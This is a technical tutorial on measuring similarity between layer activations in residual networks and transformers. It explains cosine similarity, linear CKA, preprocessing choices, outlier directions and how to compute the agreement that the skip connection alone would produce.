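# Comparing activation embeddings across the layers of residual networks

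## Why adjacent layers agree, and three things the agreement can mean

In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. To learn what such a network does at different depths, researchers often compare its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce for a given input. They usually find that neighbouring layers have similar activations. Some of this similarity comes from the architecture. Because the sum includes the block's input, the two can be similar even if the block has added something new and important. No single similarity score separates this built-in agreement from the more interesting kinds.

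### The residual update

Each layer of a network takes a vector of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on a new vector. A few layers make a block. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps one vector per token. Each block in turn updates these vectors using an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each token separately.

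Call the vector that enters block l, for one token or one image, the state h_l. Call the vector that the block adds to it the write, F_l(h_l). The residual update is

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

and the path along which h_l travels unchanged is the skip connection. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced this form to cure a training problem. Beyond a certain depth, extra layers made ordinary networks worse even on their own training data. On the ImageNet photograph collection a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one; with skip connections the order reversed, 25.03% against 27.88%. The reasoning was that a block with little to contribute can learn a write near zero more easily than it can learn to reproduce its own input. The trained networks did turn out to have generally small writes,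 which already goes some way towards explaining why adjacent states are close.

Substituting the update into itself gives, for any later layer m,

h_m = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(m−1)(h_(m−1))

so every later state contains every earlier one as a summand. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this unrolled form and set out when it holds exactly: the skip connection must leave the state alone, and nothing may act on the sum after the addition. Their own 2015 blocks broke the second condition, because they applied a non-linear function to the sum. Most current language models normalise the state on its way into the attention and MLP components and leave the addition itself clean. Researchers call the running sum in a transformer the residual stream, a name that, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, reflects the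 fact that each layer adds to its input.

The first condition, that skip connections copy the state faithfully, is part of what makes very deep networks trainable, so an analyst can't expect to find a good one without it. If every skip connection halved the state, the original h_l would shrink to less than a thousandth of its size after ten blocks. Kaiming He and colleagues tried halving in a 110-layer network. It failed to train properly when they halved only the skip connections. When they halved the writes as well, its error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network.

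Although a later state contains the earlier state h_l as a summand, a block between them can cancel it completely by writing −h_l. The earlier state also influences later ones as an input to every write that follows. The term carry-over refers only to the part of a later state that the skip connection copied from the earlier one.

### Networks without skip connections

In a plain network the update is h_(l+1) = F_l(h_l), and three blocks give h_3 = F_2(F_1(F_0(h_0))), a nest of functions with no sum in it. Nothing then ties the seventeenth coordinate of one layer to the seventeenth coordinate of the next. Shuffle the units of a single hidden layer, undo the shuffle in the weights that follow, and the network computes exactly the same function. The same trick fails in a residual network, because h_l and h_(l+1) are terms in one addition: anyone who shuffles or rotates one state has to do the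 same to all of them. The layers share a coordinate system by construction. (Whether single coordinates in that system mean anything is a separate matter. Theory suggests they should not, but Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* describes evidence that in practice they do, and provisionally blames the Adam training algorithm.)

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, built very deep plain image networks, which have no residual connections, by repeating layers. In the network with eight times the original depth, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up the network. The resemblance did indicate that the later layers had little to add, and residual connections could not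 have produced it.

Kornblith and colleagues found a different pattern, a regular grid, in a 62-layer residual network. Activations recorded just after an addition resembled those recorded after other additions, but activations from inside the blocks did not. They trace the grid to the architecture, which seems clearly right, because the result depended on whether activations were recorded before or after an addition, even with the same network, images and similarity score.

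### Maps and trajectories

A state in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 768 numbers, and larger models have thousands. To view many states at once, researchers compress them into an activation embedding, a map in two or three dimensions on which each dot stands for one state. (The word "embedding" also refers to the vector with which a transformer first represents a token.) Principal component analysis, or PCA, draws the map along the directions in which the states vary most. UMAP, a non-linear method, links each state to its near neighbours and arranges the dots to keep neighbours together. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, used both methods on states from the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who in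 1991 used PCA to follow the states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

Elman followed states through time, and in a residual network one can follow them through depth. An input's trajectory is the ordered sequence of its states from the first layer to the last, which appears as a line on a map. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) used a small neural network to compress residual-stream states to two dimensions. The resulting lines curved but straightened over the layers, and the distance between successive points grew.

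In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measured trajectories in the full space, without the map. They averaged the states over the tokens of each prompt and computed the cosine similarity (defined below; 1 means the same direction) between each layer and the next. For GPT-2 they report 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter, and they interpret these levels as three phases of computation. When they ran the same architecture with random weights as a control, the similarity was above 0.92 at every layer.

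Pandey and colleagues take the control as confirmation that the phases come from training. The more important result here is that the untrained network had the closest adjacent layers, so a cosine of 0.92 can't indicate preserved learned computation. The exact values deserve some caution, since a figure caption elsewhere in the preprint mentions "mock data", but the direction of the result is what we would expect from the residual update when the writes are small.

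Suppose an analyst records the states of 500 nouns at layers 10 and 11 of a transformer and draws a separate PCA map for each layer. Both maps have animals on the left, vehicles on the right, and much the same arrangement within each group. The maps would look the same in any of three cases. Block 10 may have written something unrelated to the arrangement, and the arrangement may appear at layer 11 only because the skip connection copied it. The block may have moved the same content onto different directions, which the maps don't show because each has its own axes. Or the later blocks may use the two sets of states in the same way.

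### Cosine similarity and linear CKA

Cosine similarity compares two vectors a and b by the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score runs from −1 to 1. It ignores length, so a state that only doubles in size scores 1 against its earlier self. It depends on the coordinate system and averages over everything in the vector, including any part that all the states at a layer share. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*, a 2026 blog post that derives the layer-to-layer cosine from the size and angle of the writes, warns that this shared part can dominate the raw score.

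Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, compares two whole sets of states. Stack the states of n inputs at one layer as the rows of a matrix X, stack the states of the same inputs at another layer as the rows of Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is an easier way to think of it. For each layer, make an n-by-n table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, which records which inputs the layer places near which; write each table out as one long vector; take the cosine between the two vectors. The result lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues tested the score by training ten copies of one image network from different random starts and asking whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. Linear CKA found it 99.3% of the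 time, linear regression 45.4%, and the variants of canonical correlation, an older method, at most 15.1%.

Linear CKA compares only the tables of dot products, so it ignores any rotation or reflection of either layer, any change of overall scale, and the mean. Suppose one layer has the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the next layer rotates each by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). The cosine between each state and its successor is 0, but the table of dot products is unchanged, so linear CKA is 1.

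The two scores can also disagree in the other direction, with a high cosine and a low linear CKA. Suppose four words have the states (10, 1), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −1), so the first two words are grouped together and so are the last two. The next block changes only the second coordinate and produces (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 1) and (10, −1), which groups the first word with the third and the second with the fourth. Despite this complete regrouping, the cosine between each state and its successor is at least 0.98, because the skip connection carries the large shared 10 through unchanged. Linear CKA is 0 because it subtracts the shared part.

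Linear CKA weights each matching direction by the product of its variances in the two layers, so a direction with a hundredth of another's variance in both layers counts for one ten-thousandth as much. A block could therefore add a low-variance signal that every later block depends on and barely change the score. A low score is also inconclusive. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can agree exactly in their essential features and still score low, because unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features all change raw linear CKA.

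### What each reading predicts

**Carry-over** is one reading of the agreement between two layers: they agree because the later one contains a copy of the earlier one. On this reading, the agreement should be no greater than we would expect if the writes had their measured sizes but random directions. That expected agreement is the carry-over baseline, which we can calculate from the sizes of the writes and states. If the measured agreement equals the baseline, it is not evidence of anything beyond copying, but it doesn't rule out anything more either, since the copied part may be exactly what the later blocks need.

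In a **change of basis**, two layers hold the same content along different directions. Their cosine similarity will be low and their linear CKA high, as in the three-state example. A single rotation, fitted on some inputs with orthogonal Procrustes, will also align the two layers on held-out inputs. Residual networks limit how far the state can rotate between adjacent layers. To turn the whole state by 90 degrees, a block has to cancel the old vector and add the new one, which takes a write about 1.4 times as long as the state. Blocks with small writes therefore can't make such a large rotation of the whole state, although they can still rotate a minor part of it.

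**Preserved computation**, the strongest claim, means that two layers hold the same information in a form that later layers use in the same way. Comparing the states cannot establish that the use is the same. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) describes later layers as able to select, mix, ignore or amplify what they receive from the old state and from the new write, and Barez and colleagues urge caution about what to infer from the mere presence of information in a network. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to both states, gives partial evidence because it tests one use of the state but not how the blocks in between use it. The direct test is to give the later blocks the earlier state in place of the later one. If the computation is preserved, their output should be nearly the same.

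Deleting a block replaces h_(l+1) with h_l, because the skip connection passes h_l on unchanged. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks one at a time from a trained image network with 54 of them. Apart from the few blocks that shrink the image, no single deletion noticeably changed performance, whereas deleting any one layer of a plain 15-layer network reduced it to chance performance. Removing more blocks from the residual network raised its error smoothly, to around 0.2 with ten gone, so the writes do have some effect. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, therefore reports linear CKA between layers separately from the effect of removing each layer's write, which it tracks through the layers that follow.

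## Choosing which activations to compare and preparing them

Before computing a similarity score, an analyst decides where in the network to record activations, which tokens to keep, and whether to average, centre or rescale the recorded values. Changing any of these choices can turn a high score into a low one for the same network and inputs.

### Where to record

In most current language models each block makes two writes, one from the attention component and one from the MLP. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the order of operations:

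a_l = Attention(Norm(h_l))

ĥ_l = h_l + a_l

m_l = MLP(Norm(ĥ_l))

h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l

Norm rescales each token's vector. The write of the whole block is a_l + m_l, which equals h_(l+1) - h_l. An analyst can record a state (h_l, or ĥ_l halfway through the block), a write, or activations inside a component, such as the MLP's hidden units.

States include what the skip connection carries forward, while writes contain only what each block adds. Suppose the state is (10, 0), the next block writes (0, 1), and the block after that writes (0, −1). The states are then (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 0), and neighbouring states have a cosine of 0.995. The two writes have a cosine of −1 because the second cancels the first. The skip connection can still make writes similar, since it gives both blocks nearly the same state as input, but that similarity is at least between things the blocks computed.

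Activations inside a component do not use the coordinate system shared by the residual stream's states and the outputs that components add to it. A cosine between the hidden units of one MLP and those of the next is therefore meaningless, and comparing them requires a score that rotation does not change, such as linear CKA.

Kornblith and colleagues gave an early demonstration that the recording site matters. Their 62-layer residual network showed a grid of alternately similar and dissimilar layers. They also plotted the two sites separately, after the addition and inside the block, and in these plots layers at the same image resolution resembled each other more than layers at different resolutions. An analyst who recorded at only one site would see this coarser pattern but not the grid.

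In transformers, activations differ by component type as well as by depth. Ning and colleagues recorded activations at six points in every block of GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B. On their maps of the middle blocks, the attention outputs and MLP outputs fell in separate regions. A comparison that mixes the two will therefore show a split between component types that has little to do with depth.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, chose eleven sites per layer, none of which is the state immediately after an addition. Two of the sites are the normalised inputs to attention and to the MLP, which are rescaled copies of the state and so include the carry-over. Two others are the writes. Lee and colleagues computed linear CKA between all the sites, turned the scores into a map, and averaged each layer's position over its eleven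 sites. That suits their purpose of finding where a reasoning-trained model differs from its base version. It would be a poor measure of how much a layer changes the state, because the average mixes quantities that contain a copy of the earlier state with quantities that don't.

Ning and colleagues found that the length of the state jumps in the last block and falls after the final normalisation. If the last recording comes from after that normalisation and all the others from before it, the final step on the trajectory includes a change made by the normalisation rather than by a block.

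### Which tokens, and whether to average them

A prompt of 100 tokens gives 100 states at every layer. In models such as GPT-2 and LLaMa, each token receives information only from earlier ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. This makes it a natural choice for questions about the prompt as a whole. Lee and colleagues instead stacked the states of all tokens from all texts as the rows of one matrix, with the same row order at every site. Differences between the tokens as words then presumably account for much of what CKA compares, which may or may not suit the research question.

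The first token usually needs separate treatment. Ning and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B each vocabulary item alone as the first token, and the great majority developed states with very large norms in the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once such a massive activation (a value far larger than the rest) appears, the token's state keeps nearly the same norm and direction through the following middle layers, and that its direction is also nearly the same across inputs. The cosine similarity of its states between those layers will therefore be close to 1 whatever the text is about. Ning and colleagues left the first token out of most of their maps.

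Averaging over tokens gives one vector per prompt, but it can hide what a block did. If a block adds (0, 1) to one token's state and (0, −1) to another's, the average of the two stays the same, so the cosine between the averages before and after the block is exactly 1 even though both states changed. Pandey and colleagues computed their layer-to-layer cosines from token averages like these.

Averages also depend on how long the text is. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) treats each token's state as a vector shared by all tokens plus independent variation. Let r be the average squared length of the variation divided by the squared length of the shared vector. For two texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine between their averages is roughly

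1 − (r/2)(1/m + 1/n)

With r = 1, even unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.90 at 10 tokens each and about 0.99 at 100, because the variation averages out while the shared vector remains. Similarly, when one text is compared with itself at two layers, the cosine approaches that of the two layers' shared vectors as the text gets longer, so it carries little information about that particular text.

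The analyst may want to remove the information that averaging discards. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2 states over many texts, separately at each position, and the wave-like pattern of the model's position signal stood out at every layer. Averaging over positions instead removes that pattern and keeps the differences between texts.

In image networks, the same choice applies to positions in the image. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, flattened each image's activations into one vector, which preserves where in the image a feature appeared. They also treated each residual block as a single unit, which avoids mixing recording sites.

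### Centring, and the shared component it removes

Centring subtracts the average state at a layer from every state at that layer. Linear CKA includes this step by definition, but cosine similarity does not, and centring can change the cosine greatly. For example, each state might be the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1. If the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, the raw cosine between any two states is 100/101, or 0.99. After centring, it is about 0.

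*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a type of model that carries a running memory along the text instead of using attention. The final memory vectors for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, from cats to quantum mechanics, had an average cosine of 0.9999. By the same arithmetic, a cosine that high would require a shared part about a hundred times as long as the individual ones. Averaging over tokens in the same model gave 0.453, so the similarity depends on which activations are recorded and not on Mamba as a whole.

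Linear CKA is unaffected by the shared vector because it subtracts the mean. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* mistakenly attributes this to CKA being unchanged by any invertible linear map. As Kornblith and colleagues note, a map that stretches some directions more than others does change linear CKA.

Centring also has drawbacks. The mean depends on the chosen inputs as well as the layer, so if the inputs are 500 nouns, centring removes whatever the model represents about nouns in general. And if a block adds the same vector to every state, centred scores will not show the change, even though it may affect later blocks. It is therefore useful to report how far the mean moves from layer to layer alongside the centred scores. For a map of several layers, choosing whether to subtract each layer's own mean or one mean for all of them is part of fitting the map. Ning and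 colleagues ran PCA without centring to keep the origin in place. When the mean is large, the first axis of such a map will mostly point along it.

### Length

States usually get longer with depth. Csordás and colleagues explain that the normalisation before each component gives all the writes about the same expected length at the start of training, and the state is the running sum of those writes. For example, a hundred writes of length 1 in random directions add up to a vector of length about 10. Csordás and colleagues also measured these lengths in Llama 3.1 70B, where the state grew rapidly and the writes grew more slowly.

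This growth doesn't affect cosine similarity or linear CKA between two layers, because both ignore overall scale, but it does affect distances and maps. Ning and colleagues found that without rescaling, the long states of the later layers dominated the picture, so they first scaled every state to unit length.

Dividing all of a layer's states by one number, such as their average length, removes the growth in length with depth but keeps the differences in length between inputs. Dividing each state by its own length removes both. Only the second method changes linear CKA, sometimes by a lot. A state ten times as long as the others has a dot product with itself a hundred times as large, and CKA squares these dot products.

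Scaling activations to unit length is reasonable in language models, because each component receives the state only after a normalisation that does nearly the same thing. But length still affects how the state changes in later layers, since an update of a given size changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one. The lengths should therefore be kept and reported even when the comparison ignores them.

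For most purposes, it is safer to leave out the first token, rescale, and then centre. If one state in a hundred is a hundred times as long as the rest, it shifts the mean by the length of an ordinary state, and centring then shifts all the ordinary states in the opposite direction. Rescaling first prevents this. Centring first also leaves states close to the mean with very short vectors, mostly noise, which rescaling then stretches to full length.

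### When a few directions decide the score

*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves for a simplified case that two vectors with a very large entry in the same coordinate approach the same direction as that entry grows, regardless of their other coordinates. Centring removes the large entry if all states have it, because it is then part of the mean, but leaves it as variance if only some do.

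Suppose the states have 768 coordinates. In 767 of them the values vary independently with variance 1. The last coordinate is 100 in one state out of every hundred and 0 in the rest, which gives it a variance of 99, or about 11% of the total. Now suppose the next layer copies that one coordinate and replaces the other 767 with new, unrelated values. With enough states for chance agreement to average out, linear CKA between the two layers is

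99² / (99² + 767) = 0.93

although all but one of the coordinates have nothing in common. The single coordinate had 11% of the variance and 93% of the influence, because CKA works with squared variances.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, worked out the general case. Write λ_i for the variance along the i-th principal component of the first layer and κ_j for the variance along the j-th component of the second. Each component gives every input a score; let c_ij be the cosine between the list of scores on component i and the list on component j. Then

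CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i κ_j c_ij² / (√(Σ_i λ_i²) √(Σ_j κ_j²))

As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers, every term but one becomes negligible and CKA tends to c_11², the squared cosine between the two first components. For example, suppose two layers each have a variance of 90 along the first component and 1 along each of ten others, and c_11 is 0.95 (c_11² = 0.9025). CKA is 0.901 if the ten minor components of one layer are unrelated to those of the other and 0.903 if they match perfectly, so the score barely depends on how ten of the eleven directions compare.

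Nguyen and colleagues found that a small number of images were responsible for a pattern in large image networks, in which a long series of consecutive layers all have high CKA with one another. These images had scores on the first principal component that were orders of magnitude above the median. They also looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one training run and white ones in another run of the same architecture. A plain image in the right shade of blue produced even larger activations than the photograph it came from. When they left out the 10% of images with the highest scores, the block of similar layers vanished in all three runs of a 164-layer residual network, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The pattern also occurs in networks without residual connections, so residual connections carrying activations forward can't be the whole explanation.

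Language models have the same weakness. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of Qwen3-4B with those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Linear CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle layers and varied little between pairs of layers, even though the models scored 82.9 and 24.5 on a set of mathematics problems. In all five models examined, the largest coordinate had a typical size 32 to 83 times that of the median coordinate. Removing the largest 1% of coordinates from each model brought the best-matching layers closer to corresponding depths, and CKA between the two last layers was then only 0.38. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two layers of one model.

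### Finding the dominant directions

The first thing to look at is how the variance divides among the principal components and among the single coordinates. The participation ratio puts the division among components into one number:

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

If k components share the variance equally and the rest have none, PR is k. For the layer with variances of 90 and ten times 1, PR is 100²/8110, or 1.2. For the layer with the one rare, large coordinate, PR is 71 out of a possible 768, which looks healthy even though that coordinate supplied 93% of the CKA score. The largest squared variance as a share of the sum of all the squared variances, λ_1²/Σ_i λ_i², is a better warning sign for CKA, and it is 0.93 for that layer.

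Other measures of effective dimension may miss the problem completely. Sciandra and colleagues also considered the numerical rank, which counts the components whose variance exceeds a thousandth of the largest variance. The same layer has all 768 dimensions by that count.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that language models differ widely in how concentrated their variance is. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the largest activations reached about 8000, and models with such values in their middle layers needed only one or two components to account for 50 to 90% of the variance there. In Llama-3-8B the largest values were 30 to 40, in the final layers, and models like it needed hundreds of components at every depth. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the concentration moderate, with the largest coordinate holding about 9% of the variance on average across its models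 and the top five about 19%. These figures are somewhat reassuring for reported variance shares but less so for CKA, as the 11% coordinate above suggests. Such a coordinate would have less influence in real models, though, because they spread the remaining variance less evenly than that example does.

Finding out what the dominant direction consists of also helps. It may be a single coordinate that is large in many states, or it may come from a handful of unusual inputs, like the blue photographs. A massive activation on the first token fits both descriptions. Sorting the coordinates by variance and the states by their score on the first component will usually identify the source.

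### Recomputing without them

If a few inputs are responsible, you can leave them out, as Nguyen and colleagues did. If a few coordinates are responsible, you can remove or cap them. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* caps the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from their mean and recomputes its measures. If a dominant direction runs across many coordinates, you can project it out by replacing the centred states X with X − XVVᵀ, where the columns of V are the dominant directions, each of unit length and at right angles to the others.

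Any coordinate removed from one layer should be removed from every layer in the comparison. The layers of a residual network share their coordinates, so the analyst can use one list for all of them. Removing each layer's own largest directions would leave different subspaces at different depths, which might cause part of any fall in the score. As a control, removing the same number of coordinates at random shows how much the score falls from having fewer of them.

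The original score still belongs in the write-up, because the model may depend on the dominant directions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that such outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens, and *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) steers a model's behaviour in a given subject area using the dimensions most active in that area. Yang and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They trained the smaller Qwen model to match the larger one's states at all layers as well as its output, and it scored 55.57 on the mathematics problems. When they excluded the largest coordinates from the matching of states, it scored 45.25. Excluding them made almost no difference to their preferred method, which matches only the last layer and only for the first ten training steps (59.72 against 59.35). By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues trained image networks with a penalty on the dominant component,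 which eliminated the block of similar layers without harming performance on new images. The importance of dominant directions therefore varies from case to case and can't be judged from their variance alone.

For the invented layers with 768 coordinates, the two versions would read as follows.

| | Largest share of variance | Participation ratio | Linear CKA with next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 11% | 71 | 0.93 |
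| Without the large coordinate | 0.1% | 767 | 0 |

A reader who saw only the first row would think the block changed very little, although it replaced 767 coordinates. The second row alone doesn't show that one signal, possibly an important one, came through intact.

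## Computing how much agreement the skip connection gives by itself

The carry-over baseline is the agreement to expect between two layers if the blocks between them had written only noise. For cosine similarity, it depends only on the length of the writes relative to the state. For linear CKA, it also depends on how the states and writes are spread across directions, so a write as long as the state can give a baseline of 0.97, 0.50 or 0.25.

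### The cosine between an earlier and a later state

Let S be the sum of all the writes between layer l and a later layer m, so that h_m = h_l + S. The relative write size, rho, is ‖S‖/‖h_l‖, and phi is the angle between h_l and S. The dot product of the two states is

h_l · h_m = ‖h_l‖² (1 + rho cos phi)

and the length of the later state follows from

‖h_m‖² = ‖h_l‖² (1 + rho² + 2 rho cos phi)

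Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos(h_l, h_m) = (1 + rho cos phi) / √(1 + rho² + 2 rho cos phi)

*The hidden graphs behind residual connections* gives this formula and its behaviour for small and large rho. When rho is small, the cosine is about 1 − ½ rho² sin² phi, so halving the write cuts the cosine's distance from 1 to about a quarter. When rho is very large, the cosine approaches cos phi, because the later state consists almost entirely of writes. The formula is exact for any pair of layers in a trained or untrained network.

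A write in a random direction is nearly at right angles to the state. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. Setting phi to 90 degrees leaves

cos(h_l, h_m) = 1 / √(1 + rho²)

If a block added pure noise 0.3 times as long as the state (rho = 0.3), the cosine between neighbouring layers would be about 0.958.

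No write of that size could lower the cosine much further. If the state has length 1, the later state lies on a sphere of radius rho around the state's tip. The cosine is lowest when the line from the origin to the later state is tangent to this sphere, where it equals √(1 − rho²), or 0.954 for rho = 0.3. Every write of this size, whether it is noise or the decisive step in a calculation, therefore gives a cosine between 0.954 and 1. A cosine well above the random-write value means the write lies largely along the state and mostly changes its length. For example, if cos phi is 0.9, the cosine between the layers is 0.995.

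A high cosine therefore can't show that a layer does nothing. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) argues that a layer very similar to its predecessor adds little new information, and classifies the layers in its models whose similarities exceed 95% as "idle". Some of those layers may well be idle, but any write shorter than 0.31 times the length of the state will pass a 95% threshold whatever it contains, and a random write will pass at up to 0.33 times.

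### How far real writes are from random ones

The writes in trained networks do not have random directions. Csordás and colleagues measured rho and cos phi in Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. Relative write size was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine between write and state started near zero, became mostly positive, then was mostly negative until the middle of the network, where it turned positive again. They interpret a positive value as strengthening features already in the state, a negative value as erasing them, and zero as writing something new.

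*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) repeated part of this analysis on other models. Writes were nearly at right angles to the state in the middle layers and more aligned with it later, except in Phi-1, where the trend appeared to reverse. In the Pythia models, the write–state cosine was noticeably lower on problems that needed more reasoning steps. The paper interprets this as a sign of more novel computation, which may be right, but a random write also has a cosine near zero with the state, so the angle doesn't distinguish a new result from noise. Csordás and colleagues add that new features won't show up in the cosine if the same write also erases or strengthens old ones.

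These departures from 90 degrees have little effect on the agreement between neighbouring layers. With rho = 0.3, the agreement is 0.967 when the cosine between the write and the state is +0.3, 0.954 when it is −0.3, and 0.958 for a random write.

Typical values of rho depend on the model. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) divided the length of each write by the length of the state after the addition and averaged this ratio over layers. They report 0.54 for the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 0.37 for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 for the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. If the write is at right angles to the incoming state, a ratio of r corresponds to a cosine of √(1 − r²), so the baselines for adjacent layers are roughly 0.84, 0.93 and 0.98. The baseline is higher in the deeper models, so cosines near 1 between adjacent layers of Llama and Qwen models should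 be compared with these baselines. An average over layers gives only a rough figure, so an analyst should compute the baseline separately for each pair of layers. It is also better to compute the baseline for each input and then average the results than to put an average rho into the formula, because a few very long writes can distort the average rho.

### Layers that are further apart

Suppose each block adds a random write 0.3 times as long as the state it receives. Each write multiplies the squared length of the state by 1.09 and leaves its dot product with the starting state unchanged, so after k blocks the cosine with the starting state is 1.09^(−k/2). This is 0.81 after five blocks, 0.65 after ten and 0.42 after twenty.

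Researchers often show such scores as a heat map, a grid with one coloured cell for every pair of layers. Even meaningless writes of this kind would produce a band along the diagonal that fades gradually towards the off-diagonal corners. A reader could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that the network refines its answer step by step.

The band has the same width everywhere because the writes grow with the state. If the writes are instead orthogonal and equal in length, and the state at layer i is the sum of i of them, the cosine between layers i and j is √(i/j). The cosine is then 0.71 between layers 2 and 4 and 0.95 between layers 20 and 22. The band widens with depth until the later layers form a plateau, even though every block adds the same amount of noise.

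For distant layers, it matters whether the baseline uses the length of the summed writes or the lengths of the individual ones. Take a state of length 1 and ten writes of length 0.3, each at right angles to the state:

- If the writes are also at right angles to one another, their sum has length 0.95 and the cosine between the first and last states is 0.73.
- If they all point the same way, the sum has length 3 and the cosine is 0.32.
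- If they cancel in pairs, the sum is zero and the cosine is 1.

Two baselines are worth computing. One uses the lengths of the individual writes and assumes that they neither reinforce nor cancel each other, so a measured cosine that differs from this baseline may reflect reinforcement or cancellation. The other uses the measured sum of the writes, which already includes any reinforcement or cancellation, so comparing the cosine with it tests only the angle between the sum and the starting state.

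*Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports what a reader needs for the baseline based on the measured sum. Using 1,000 windows of 1,024 tokens, it measures the average cosine between layers and the average relative displacement (rho for the summed writes) at each layer separation. Adjacent states were highly similar, but the changes accumulated over depth.

### Centring changes the baseline too

The state and the write need the same preprocessing. If the analyst centres the states before computing the cosine, rho must be computed from centred states and centred writes, and the centred rho can be much larger than the raw value.

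The earlier example of a block regrouping four words shows why. All four states had a first coordinate of 10, and the block flipped the second coordinate, 1 or −1, for two of them. The raw cosine averages 0.99. Using the root-mean-square lengths of the writes and states, rho is 0.14, so the right-angle formula also gives 0.99. On the raw states, the block looks as though it added a little noise. Centring removes the shared 10, which raises rho to 1.41 and lowers the baseline to 0.58. The measured cosine now averages 0, well below the baseline, because the block reversed the positions of two of the words.

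*Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026), a follow-up to the blog post on residual connections, lists this kind of offset as one of the weaknesses of raw cosine similarity.

### The baseline for linear CKA

The following formula for linear CKA is a derivation from the score's definition rather than a published result. It makes these assumptions:

- There are many inputs compared with the effective number of dimensions.
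- Each input's write is independent of its state.
- The writes vary equally in all d directions, where d is the width of the state.
- The states and writes are centred, and rho is the root-mean-square length of the writes divided by that of the states.

As before, let λ_i be the variance of the states along their i-th principal component. The total variance of the states is Σ_i λ_i, so that of the writes is rho² Σ_i λ_i, and each of the d directions receives an equal share of it:

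v = rho² Σ_i λ_i / d

Along component i, the later layer has variance λ_i + v. The covariance between the two layers is still λ_i, because the write is unrelated to the state. In large samples, the definition of linear CKA therefore becomes

CKA = Σ_i λ_i² / √(Σ_i λ_i² · Σ_i (λ_i + v)²)

The last sum expands to Σ_i λ_i² + 2v Σ_i λ_i + d v². Substituting for v and dividing by Σ_i λ_i² brings in the participation ratio, PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i², and gives

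CKA = 1 / √(1 + (PR/d)(2 rho² + rho⁴))

If PR/d is 0.02, or about 15 effective dimensions out of 768, a random write with the same norm as the state (rho = 1) lowers the cosine to 0.71 but linear CKA only to 0.97. The write spreads its variance evenly over all 768 directions, while the states have most of theirs in a few. Each of those few receives only 1/768 of the write's variance, and CKA gives little weight to the other directions. If one or two directions hold most of the states' variance, PR/d is smaller still and the baseline is even closer to 1.

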